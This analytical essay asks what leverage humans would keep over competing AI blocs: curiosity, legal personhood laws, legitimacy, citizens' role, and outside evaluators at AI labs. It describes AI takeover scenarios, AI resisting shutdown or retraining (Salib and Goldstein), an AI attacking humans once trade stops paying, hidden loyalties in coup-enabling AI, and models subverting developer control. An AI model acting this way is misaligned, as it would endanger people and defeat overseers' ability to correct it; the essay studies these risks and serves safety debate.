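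Some people hope that AIs would keep humans around out of curiosity. When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would favor humanity, because humanity is more interesting than its absence.

The winning AI bloc might still value humans as a source of data. Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilization, and if they died out, nobody could rerun their history to test a theory about it. People also keep producing new languages, jokes and religions, so an AI interested in them would always have more to study. This value doesn't depend on having a rival, and it would remain after robots learned to do every job. Keeping people might also take only a small share of a rich coalition's resources.

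*If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that wanted variety could design its own, more diverse minds. It also says that people tend to start with a pleasant outcome and then invent reasons why an AI would want it. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the reasons are wrong. For example, an AI interested in how evolution produces intelligence couldn't find out by studying only minds it had designed.

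A more serious problem is that an AI could study humans without keeping many of them or letting them live freely. A researcher needs a random sample of about 10,000 people to estimate how common an opinion is to within about one percentage point. A sample of a million would reduce the error to about a tenth of a point. A few billion more people would add very little, except for studying rare traits or events that occur only in very large societies, such as global financial crises.

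Przewalski's horse, a wild species from Central Asia, survived because people found it worth keeping. It disappeared from the wild in the 1960s, and the horses alive today descend from about a dozen animals bred in captivity. Keepers returned some horses to the wild after the species had spent decades in zoos.

Captivity changes behavior, so an AI that wanted to know how free people live would have to leave some of them free. But it might need only one free society and could experiment on the others. Famines and wars would also interest a curious AI, and if it didn't care about people, it would have no reason to prevent them.

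## Legal standing to sign, own and sue

An AI system can choose a warehouse, negotiate the rent and write the lease, but today it can't be the tenant. As Gervais and Nay explain in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (2023), only "persons" can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and the law recognizes only humans and artificial persons, such as corporations. An AI system is neither, and the law treats it as property, like the computer it runs on.

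When an AI agent accepts terms or places an order online, the agreement binds the person or company using the agent. This is true even when two programs make a contract that no human looks at, which is valid under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted.

A bloc would therefore need people or companies to sign its contracts, hold its bank accounts and bring its claims. It would also need someone to be liable for damages if, for example, an AI-driven forklift injures a visitor. Some professions are also closed to AI. In April 2026, Delaware's governor approved an act (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) that stops AI agents from getting licenses as physician assistants or calling themselves doctors.

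### What US states had decided by late 2026

Several US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) counts at least four such states as of November 2026. Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed similar bans. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Under a Wisconsin bill, an AI couldn't own property, run a corporation or be a party to a lawsuit (SUD.UA, *Штат Вісконсін у США може заборонити шлюби між людьми та штучним інтелектом*, "Wisconsin may ban marriages between people and AI").

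Some of these lawmakers are mainly worried about companies escaping blame. Maynard fears that the operator of a self-driving car could blame the car for a crash. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* on a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. California has dealt with blame without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), people who develop, modify or use an AI can't defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

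A ban on AI personhood might not stop an AI from acting through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to arrange this more than ten years ago. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow an AI's decisions, gives it some assets and then resigns as its only member. The company is still a legal person, but no human owns or runs it. Gervais and Nay note that some states allow an LLC to have no members, for example when all the partners have died. Courts generally apply the internal rules of the state that created a company, so such a company could operate nationwide even if only one state allowed it.

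Bayern's method remains largely untested. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and a judge might not let an operating agreement override this.

Delaware is considering a more straightforward route, an "artificial intelligence company," or AIC, that would be managed by an AI agent and wouldn't need any directors or employees. It could own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and engage in any lawful business except banking. But the draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), still requires each AIC to have one member, similar to an owner, who can be a living person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the member wouldn't owe the company's debts unless it let the company run short of capital or used it to break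 the law or commit fraud.

Delaware's secretary of state announced the plan in Fortune (2026) with John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 article and founded a company that encodes laws into AI systems. They argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates a clear target for anyone seeking damages. But TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, told Delaware's governor that powerful AI companies and their investors could use the plan to avoid responsibility for reckless actions. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) raises the same concern in economic terms. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many, each with too little money to compensate its victims.

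According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the bill was still pending at the end of November 2026, with the legislature due to return in January.

### Who controls the right to sign

Nearly every adult can sign a lease, and a bloc that needed a company director could choose among billions of people. One person can also sign for hundreds of companies, so competition would push the price of a signature down to almost nothing. Because the law creates the need for a signature, any leverage belongs to the governments that can change that law.

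Those governments aren't united. Delaware gets more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from the companies registered there. Fasken reports that the secretary of state has cited income from AICs as one reason for the proposal. Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away, and supporters also warn that AI commerce could move offshore if US states do nothing. Any one government may therefore sell the legal standing that the others are trying to withhold. The others could refuse to recognize its AI companies, but they would lose some trade.

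### Why the contest matters

A bloc would gain most from legal standing if its rival didn't have it. Suppose courts let bloc A's human-led companies buy chips and insure buildings, but freeze bloc B's accounts, and B loses 10 of its 100 units of strength while A keeps all 100. Under Tullock's rule, each bloc's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, so A's chance rises from 50 percent to 100/190, or 52.6 percent. If winning is worth 1,000 to A, this advantage is worth 26.3. If the courts treated both blocs equally, neither would have this advantage, but each would still want someone to sign for its chips.

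This assumes that courts can find a bloc's property and police can seize it. An American court could do little to a bloc that keeps all its servers in a country it controls.

A victorious coalition would write and enforce the rules, so it could declare its AIs' signatures valid. It could replace human directors just by rewording those rules, whereas replacing line crews might take decades because someone has to build the robots. The Delaware draft does part of this in one line, which defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to a company's manager.

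A human who carries liability would lose value in the same way. Fasken points out that executives behave partly because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and an AI manager has none of these fears. A human director therefore reassures a company's customers today. But if nobody could punish the coalition, a human signature would give its trading partners no more reason to trust it.

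### Neutral flags, 1793 to 1815

Britain and France were at war for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and merchants on both sides used neutral countries' legal standing. The British navy could seize a French or Dutch ship as enemy property, but it was supposed to leave most neutral trade alone. After France overran the Dutch Republic in 1795, Dutch owners transferred ships to neutral flags such as Prussia's and Denmark's, often only on paper. Even Kniphausen, a tiny lordship on Germany's North Sea coast, supplied foreign owners with ship papers.

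A Prussian flag was useful to a Dutch ship because of Britain's prize courts. These courts decided whether the navy could keep a captured ship, and a judge would release the ship if he believed its papers.

The United States profited especially from neutrality. American ships carried sugar and coffee from French and Spanish colonies to American ports, and merchants then shipped the goods on to Europe as neutral property. These re-exports grew from about $2 million in 1792 to $47 million in 1801. Britain and France made peace in 1802, and by 1803 re-exports had fallen to $14 million. The war resumed that year, and in 1806 re-exports reached a record $60 million.

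The neutrals' position depended on what the warring states would tolerate. In 1805, a British court ruled that landing goods briefly in America was no longer enough to protect them. Two years later, Britain bombarded neutral Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet. Britain also issued its own trading licenses, about 18,000 in 1810, and a merchant who held one had less need of a neutral flag. The United States banned its own ships from foreign trade at the end of 1807 and went to war with Britain in 1812, so peace alone didn't end the boom. The short peace of 1802 and 1803 is better evidence of how peace affected this trade.

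After 1815, American re-exports stayed below $20 million a year for the rest of the decade. Exports of America's own products, above all cotton, reached $65 million in 1816, up from $49 million in 1807. High cotton prices helped, but Europeans also still wanted cotton in peacetime, while they no longer needed an American flag to get Caribbean sugar past the British navy.

People who lent their names to an AI bloc's companies would be providing legal status, much as American merchants once provided a neutral flag. After one side won, they might be worse off than those merchants, who could turn to cotton because nobody had conquered the United States.

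### Giving AIs rights of their own

If human legal standing will be worth little after a victory, people might do better to trade it away while blocs still want it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, which corporations already have. They aim to prevent war between AI and humanity.

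They argue that current law makes conflict between people and AIs likely. An AI company owns its systems and would rather replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The first AI can't achieve its own goals if the company shuts it down or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and all-out war is worth 1 to each, while a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

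A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work, because humans could revoke it later and AIs would gain only what humans lose. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help either if they already expect to be shut down.

Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain. People might give an AI some computing power in return for a cancer treatment, in a deal small enough for a court to enforce. If such deals are worth 1 a year to each side and both expect five more years of them, trade adds 5 to the 3 that peace is worth without it. The total of 8 is more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace lasts only if each side expects it from the other. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs the rights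 to sign contracts, own property and sue would help here too, by signaling that humans intend to trade.

The better choice depends on how long the relationship will last. With only one more year of trade ahead, peace is worth 4, and the surprise attack is again the better choice. An AI that expected to stop needing people next year might therefore attack now, even if today's trade was profitable.

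Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three levels of power:

- Low-power AIs are weak enough for people to control in the long run, so rights make little difference to the danger.
- Moderate-power AIs can resist human control, but war would cost them something and trade would benefit them. Rights could prevent a war with these systems.
- High-power AIs could defeat humanity at trivial cost and have nothing to gain from trade. "We are dead either way," the paper says of this case.

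They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach the third level. It would need to win too quickly for people to destroy the resources it wanted, and to have so much time that it gained nothing by leaving lesser jobs to people. They admit that trade could also stop being worthwhile for a weaker AI if it was short of something people need to live, such as energy. Mohseni's model makes this possibility look more serious, since independence alone can make people too expensive to keep well off.

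A bloc that attacked humans while it still had a rival would use up strength it needed against that rival, and the humans might join the other side. Neither problem remains once the rival is defeated. Winning could therefore move a bloc much closer to the third level without making it any more intelligent. Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AIs, so their argument doesn't cover this change.

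AIs could also use their earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give them rights to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private. They suggest banning AIs from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, but only as long as human courts could collect them.

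Granting these rights would end the human monopoly on legal standing, which would be hard to restore. AIs that owned banks and factories could pay lawyers to defend their position, or use more harmful means. In return, people would be able to trade with AIs, but the value of that trade would depend on what people had to sell besides their legal standing. Hoel and Aguirre consider this a terrible bargain. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, would be a slippery slope toward human disempowerment, and they want natural persons to keep control of AI systems.

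Their warning is reasonable, but keeping the monopoly is not a long-term plan either if one bloc is likely to win and ignore it. A better bargain might be to grant rights that expire. Delaware's pilot program would last 30 months and require applicants to swear that they could terminate their AI agents. If AI companies had to renew their legal standing every few years, granting it would become a continuing service that governments could withhold. Governments would no longer be providing a needed service once an AI company could operate without a permit and nobody could shut it down.

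### Whether the winners would keep the old rulebook

Legal standing might still matter after a victory if the coalition kept human law for its own use. The members of a merged coalition would need rules for who owns a mine or what happens when someone breaks a contract. Human law already has such rules, and existing contracts depend on them. Writing a new code would give each member a chance to tilt it in its own favor, so they might keep the old rules.

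This argument is stronger for a coalition of a million AI companies, which would probably need formal law, than for five AIs in constant contact, which might manage without it. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbors in close-knit communities often settle disputes through informal norms and pay little attention to the law. They reply that formal law becomes vital once strangers trade on a large scale, as they expect AIs to do.

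Winners have kept a defeated enemy's law before. When Prussia took over much of the Rhineland in 1815, the French civil code had applied in parts of it for years. Local lawyers and merchants wanted to keep the code, and it stayed in force until 1900. France gained nothing from this, but the Rhinelanders did, because they still counted as people with rights under the code.

Humans would have legal standing only if the winning coalition granted it, and the coalition could exclude them from its contract and property law. Even if humans remained legal persons, the coalition wouldn't need them to sign anything. They could own a house and sue a neighbor, but their legal standing would give them no bargaining power because every AI would have it too.

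AIs that distrusted each other might still hire human judges as referees who belonged to none of them. The AIs would have to accept waiting months for decisions that an AI could make in seconds, and believe that human judges were harder to bribe or manipulate than any AI judge they could design together.

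## Public acceptance as a source of legitimacy

A government can give a company legal standing by changing a law, but it can't make people believe that the company should rule them. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of belief legitimacy. People obey a ruler partly because they think he has a right to their obedience. They also obey out of fear, habit and self-interest, but Weber thought a ruler who relied only on these would be insecure.

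A leader can have legitimacy without legal standing. In the summer of 1944, General Charles de Gaulle was still under a death sentence from a French court. The United States didn't recognize his committee as France's government, and the Allies had prepared a military administration for the areas they would liberate. But the local authorities in Bayeux, one of the first towns the Allies freed, accepted the official de Gaulle sent to govern it. Other towns did the same, the military administration never took over, and the United States recognized de Gaulle's government in October.

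An AI bloc would want this kind of acceptance from its rival's supporters, officials and soldiers. People who change sides help a bloc more than neutral newcomers do, because the rival loses the strength that the bloc gains. In the earlier Tullock example, where the two blocs are evenly matched, officials who contribute 10 units of strength would raise a bloc's chance of winning to 55 percent if they came from its rival, but only to 52.4 percent if they had been neutral.

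Even with no rival left, a coalition would spend less on governing people who accepted its rule. Suppose it governs a million people and needs one police officer for every 100 who refuse to obey. It needs 200 officers if 2 percent refuse and 3,000 if 30 percent refuse, so the higher level of acceptance saves it the cost of 2,800 officers. If robots could do the same work for a hundredth of the price, acceptance would save only as much as 28 officers cost.

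The coalition would gain almost nothing from public acceptance if it had police robots and no longer needed people's work or taxes, because most disobedience would then do it no harm. If it had the robots but still needed human engineers, it could punish them for staying home, but it would have trouble telling a deliberately slow repair from a difficult one, so willing engineers would be more useful than frightened ones. If it needed nobody's work but had few robots, it would still worry about people cutting its power lines.

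Public acceptance is a continuing service, since people can withdraw it at any time. That doesn't guarantee that they will get much in return. A coalition could win acceptance by treating people well, but propaganda might take fewer resources.

### Why states have needed their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served ordinary people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An educated workforce and a motivated army made a country stronger, which gave its rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection works mainly because most people pay without anyone forcing them.

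Citizens visibly influence a state through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on people to do its work matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known state has had it. A dictator who ignores elections still needs police officers, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows him.

A rentier state comes closest to being an exception. It lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could reduce a government's dependence on its citizens much further, because AI companies would pay most of the taxes and AI systems would do the work of clerks, soldiers and judges.

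States could stop depending on their citizens without a coup or a power-hungry AI. A ministry that automates its offices saves money, and a country that keeps people in its army may fall behind one that doesn't. Rivalry therefore pushes states in this direction, just as it would push AI blocs to replace their human workers before either side had won.

Elections could continue even if politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain what existing ones mean. If people had no work and lived on government payments, the state would have leverage over them instead of the other way round.

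Norway is a problem for the comparison with oil states. It was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, so good institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people's work, including on the oil platforms, and no oil state has ever been able to do without human police and soldiers. We can therefore use oil states to test only part of the argument.

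### Fewer people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a related argument about sudden seizures of power. Overthrowing a government today requires many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. A leader with AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would need to persuade far fewer people. The systems might be openly loyal to him, or someone might have built in a loyalty that inspectors couldn't detect. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it against everyone else.

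Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the plot. A plot that needs 100 people succeeds about 37 percent of the time, while one that needs five succeeds about 95 percent. Real plots can survive some refusals, and people watch what others do before they decide, which can help either the plotters or their opponents. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

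Such refusals may be less common than this argument implies. If ordinary soldiers were a strong check on plotters, conscript armies should protect democracies better than professional armies do, because conscripts are civilians serving for a short time. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, found no sign that they do. In 1961, French conscripts disobeyed their officers and helped defeat a revolt against de Gaulle, but Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973. Soldiers who want to refuse have to coordinate, which is hard in a well-run army.

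However, this comparison is between two kinds of human army. People in a professional force can also refuse orders, and its officers may matter more than its lower ranks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a leader would succeed if nobody in his army could disobey.

### Votes for soldiers

For about a century, starting in the 1850s, states needed especially large numbers of ordinary men as soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) explain this in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to find much of its food wherever it marched, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could bring supplies from home. France first made major use of them in war in 1859, and the great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger after that.

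Later inventions had the opposite effect. Missiles and precision weapons let a state destroy targets from far away, which made massed soldiers less useful and easier to hit. After 1970, the share of the population that the great powers mobilized for war fell to roughly its pre-1859 level. The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence for the earlier rise, because great powers fought few wars after 1970. The statistical link between cruise missiles and smaller armies also disappears if one leaves out both world wars.

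Ingesson and colleagues tested whether men gained political rights while states needed them to fight. Their data covered 1,371 cases, each of them one year in a country where some men still couldn't vote. In 47 of these cases, the country gave the vote to more men. They estimated the chance of this in a given year:

- 11.9 percent for a country with conscription that was at war
- 2.3 percent for a country with conscription that was at peace
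- about 1.5 percent for a country without conscription, whether or not it was at war

These results suggest that governments were granting the vote in return for dangerous service. Conscription made little difference in peacetime, when conscripts were unlikely to die. It also didn't make countries more likely to give women the vote separately, which is to be expected, since armies very rarely conscripted women. The sample of forty-seven extensions of the vote is small, but the pattern held in several other versions of the test.

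Rulers might instead have feared the men they had armed. Ingesson and colleagues reasoned that this danger would be greatest when soldiers came home, and that frightened rulers would offer wider reforms, such as giving up control over who formed the government. They found no link between conscription and wider democratic reform, even right after wars. But Aidt and Jensen (2014) found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when revolutionary events in neighboring countries made revolution seem more likely at home. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

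The reason people won the vote affects how much bargaining power they would keep with AI blocs after one side wins. If rulers granted it because they feared revolution, people could still threaten to revolt after a foreign rival had gone. If rulers granted it in return for military service, people would lose much of their bargaining power when the war ended.

In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni proposes another way rivalry could spread voting rights. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so they are more willing to vote for weapons spending. A ruling elite could therefore give poorer citizens the vote to help its country arm against an enemy.

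### What happened to the rights afterward

Most states that granted rights when they needed soldiers didn't take them back once the need passed, which suggests that military need wasn't their only reason. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918. The same law barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years, which fits the idea that the vote was a reward for service. But Britain didn't disenfranchise its veterans when they went home, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Democracies also didn't withdraw the vote when their armies shrank after 1970.

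Voting rights may have survived partly because voters can vote out a party that tries to take them away, a power that a pension or a medal doesn't give. Democracies also still needed former soldiers to work and pay taxes, so Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the need for citizens had changed but hadn't ended. A coalition that needed no soldiers, workers or taxpayers would be in a position that no democracy has yet been in, so the survival of voting rights is only modest grounds for hope.

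Many Black Americans gained the vote after the Civil War and later lost it. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the war, and in 1870 a constitutional amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. From 1890, southern states got around the amendment with poll taxes, literacy tests and other measures. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. The Scholars Strategy Network's summary of work by the historian Alexander Keyssar describes "huge reversals" in African-American suffrage.

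The politicians who took away the vote mostly represented the side that had lost the war, and they did it 25 years or more after the fighting ended, so this was not simply a case of winners discarding their allies. But by then the federal government had withdrawn the troops who protected Black voters, and the Republican Party, which had led the Union, could win national elections without the South. Black voters' former allies no longer had a reason to enforce the legal right to vote, which was of little use without enforcement.

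Chinese peasants lost a wartime reward sooner. Onorato and colleagues mention land reform as an example of the equality that can accompany a mass army. During the civil war, which they won in 1949, the Communists took land from landlords and gave it to peasants, many of whom fought for them. By the end of 1956, the same leaders had moved nearly all peasant households into cooperatives that owned the land collectively. They had planned to collectivize farming eventually and wanted grain for the cities. Victory made the peasants' support less urgent, though it didn't create these aims.

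### Stalin's bargain with the Orthodox Church

The Soviet government's treatment of the Russian Orthodox Church also seems at first to fit the prediction that winners withdraw their concessions. By 1939, the government had closed all but a few hundred of the tens of thousands of churches open before the revolution and had killed or imprisoned many of the clergy. When Germany invaded in June 1941, Metropolitan Sergius, the acting head of the church, called on believers to defend the country. The church later raised money for a column of tanks. Meanwhile, the Germans let thousands of churches reopen in the territory they occupied, so both sides were offering concessions to believers.

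On September 4, 1943, Joseph Stalin received Sergius and two other senior churchmen in the Kremlin. Four days later, a council of bishops elected Sergius patriarch of Moscow, a post that had been empty since 1925. The state let the church train priests again and open more churches. By 1949, the church had more than 14,000 churches, including many that had reopened under the Germans.

Stalin made this bargain after the Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk, so he was not desperate for help. He was about to take back regions full of newly opened churches, and a loyal patriarch could help him control them. He may also have wanted to impress Britain and the United States before he met their leaders in Tehran that November. The church's support was therefore useful both for the war and for ruling afterward.

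From 1958 to 1964, the government under Nikita Khrushchev reversed much of the bargain. It closed most of the seminaries and thousands of churches. By the mid-1960s, fewer than 8,000 churches were open, down from more than 13,000.

The mass closures began 13 years after Germany's defeat. That delay is hard to explain if believers lost out because the war was over. Stalin had largely stopped allowing new churches to open by about 1948, which fits the prediction better, but he didn't close churches on nearly this scale.

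The Cold War alone may not explain the delay. Soviet churchmen could promote the country's policies abroad, but the rivalry was still intense when Khrushchev began closing churches. In 1961, at the height of his campaign, the Russian church joined the World Council of Churches. The state could close parishes and still use a few bishops abroad.

The change of ruler is a better explanation. Khrushchev wanted to revive communist ideology after Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1961 his party promised to build a communist society within about 20 years. Religion had no place in that society. The mass church closures largely stopped after his colleagues removed him in October 1964, although most of the churches did not reopen.

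This makes the Soviet case weak evidence that victory itself leads rulers to break their promises. It does show that believers were vulnerable to whatever the leader wanted, because they had no vote that could remove Khrushchev and no court that would stop him. People who relied on a promise from a victorious coalition could face the same danger if it later changed its leaders or replaced its AI systems.

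### AI systems that want permission

Public acceptance is most likely to keep its value if AI systems want it for its own sake. Developers are already trying to train something like this. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by whether its holder gained it through processes that people widely recognize as fair, whether others can still check or undo it, and whether the holder acts openly. It also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme, illegitimate control over society, whatever the arguments for doing so.

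Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an official might. If this works, AI systems that replace a leader's officials can still refuse his orders.

An AI with these values would still want human approval after its last rival was gone, even if it could do all the work and enforce every rule by machine. Wanting approval is different from caring about people's welfare, since an AI might make people comfortable without asking their permission. It could also last longer than concern for welfare. In Mohseni's model, the care that protects people has to grow with the AI's capability, but an AI that treated legitimacy as a fixed rule wouldn't weigh it against what it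 could gain.

Publishing a document doesn't prove that training produced these values, and Anthropic admits that its methods are imperfect. An AI might learn to talk about legitimacy without caring about it. Or it might care about approval but get it by manipulating people. Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling Claude to be honest and not to influence people in ways that bypass their judgment, but whether Claude follows those rules depends on the same training.

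The document also doesn't give the general public authority over Claude. Anthropic has the final say on questions of safety, through its official decision-making, because current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude. If the company engages in extreme misconduct, Claude should instead stop helping and become passive. Deferring to a legitimate authority can therefore mean deferring to a few people. Everyone else benefits only if those people answer to the public, or if the AI's idea of a fair process includes the public's consent.

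A bloc made up of such AIs would also have a handicap in a contest, because it would have to ask permission while its rival acted, and refuse some methods its rival would use. It might make up for this if enough people supported it, since they would have good reason to prefer a bloc that would still want their approval after it won. But they would have to be able to tell that its values were genuine, because a rival would have every reason to claim the same values.

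## Human inspection and correction of AI systems

A bloc that promises to respect people's wishes after it wins may be lying, and outsiders can't find out by reading its announcements. Somebody has to examine the AI systems themselves and change them if something is wrong. People call all of this oversight, but the word covers three services with different customers:

- Verifying an agreement means checking that a rival keeps a promise, such as a limit on new data centers. The customer is the other side.
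- Internal checking means looking for faults or disloyalty in a bloc's own systems. The customer is the bloc itself.
- Forced correction means retraining an AI or shutting it down against its wishes. The customer is whoever wants the AI to behave differently.

### Why rivals might want human inspectors

In the earlier bargaining example, war was worth 0.4 of all resources to each of two equal blocs, and a peaceful, even split was worth 0.5. If neither bloc would trust the split without inspectors, inspection is worth up to 0.1 to each. Inspectors don't help either bloc win, so their work has no contest value in the strict sense. But it still depends on the rivalry, because once one bloc has beaten or absorbed the other, there is no split left to verify.

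The blocs might prefer human inspectors to AI ones. Neither would want to let in its rival's AIs, which could copy its designs in seconds. Somebody would have to build a neutral AI, and each bloc would suspect the other of tampering with it. Human inspectors can't memorize a large AI model, and they have their own reason to want the agreement to hold, since a war could kill them. But either bloc could bribe or threaten them, and an AI that was good at persuasion might fool them.

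Few people would earn a living inspecting and correcting AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material around the world with a few hundred inspectors. Many people could learn the job, so competition would probably keep inspectors' pay far below what peace was worth to the blocs.

A winner might still want to inspect the side it had beaten, but it wouldn't need neutral inspectors. They are useful when both sides have to believe the findings, and a winner doesn't need the loser to believe them. After the First World War, the Allies used their own officers for the commission that supervised Germany's disarmament, which stayed until 1927.

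### Asking the enemy to keep its humans

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that the best form of arms control might involve each nation insisting that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. A nation could insist on this without trusting the enemy's officers, as long as it feared them less than autonomous weapons that pursued military goals without compassion.

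Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov's job was to notify his superiors, who might have ordered a counterattack, but he decided that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. They also cite simulations in which five language models, acting as national leaders, all escalated conflicts. Those models are now old, and simulations differ from real wars, but the results give little reason to think that an AI would have been as cautious as Petrov.

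If states accepted this argument, each side would demand that the other keep its human officers, while being tempted to replace its own with machines because they are faster.

Inspectors would find this kind of cheating hard to detect. During the Cold War, they could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. But according to Fujimoto and Benz, no method exists to verify whether an advanced AI will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Counting officers wouldn't help much either, because an army could leave them at their desks and give them ten seconds to approve each strike. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that people who approve an AI's actions can get used to the requests, misunderstand the risk or accept a recommendation because it sounds confident.

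Foreign demand for these officers would also end with the rivalry, though citizens of the winning state might still want people in charge of its weapons.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar promise, committing his company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei wanted the industry to slow AI development, and in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he called these evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to do so. If companies agreed to slow down, each would want to know that the others weren't cheating.

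Anthropic started a month later, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work and that it was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio. METR's team has six members, who use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove material in a few narrow categories. It generally doesn't show them how its models are designed, because evaluators may also work for other companies and could easily remember a good idea for building a model, even though they couldn't memorize the model itself.

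METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A rival would want to know this before agreeing to slow down. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Rivals therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, because the rivalry that makes inspection useful also led Anthropic to withhold evidence.

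OpenAI's program is more limited. On November 16, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organizations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models. METR will look for misbehavior in one large training run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

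Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of research teams and choose which employees the teams can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies there that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

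The most relevant criticism, from the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments are internal checks. It would be a different job for evaluators to tell Anthropic whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down, or to tell OpenAI the same about Anthropic, and so far only METR's work at Anthropic comes close to it.

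Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent either, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

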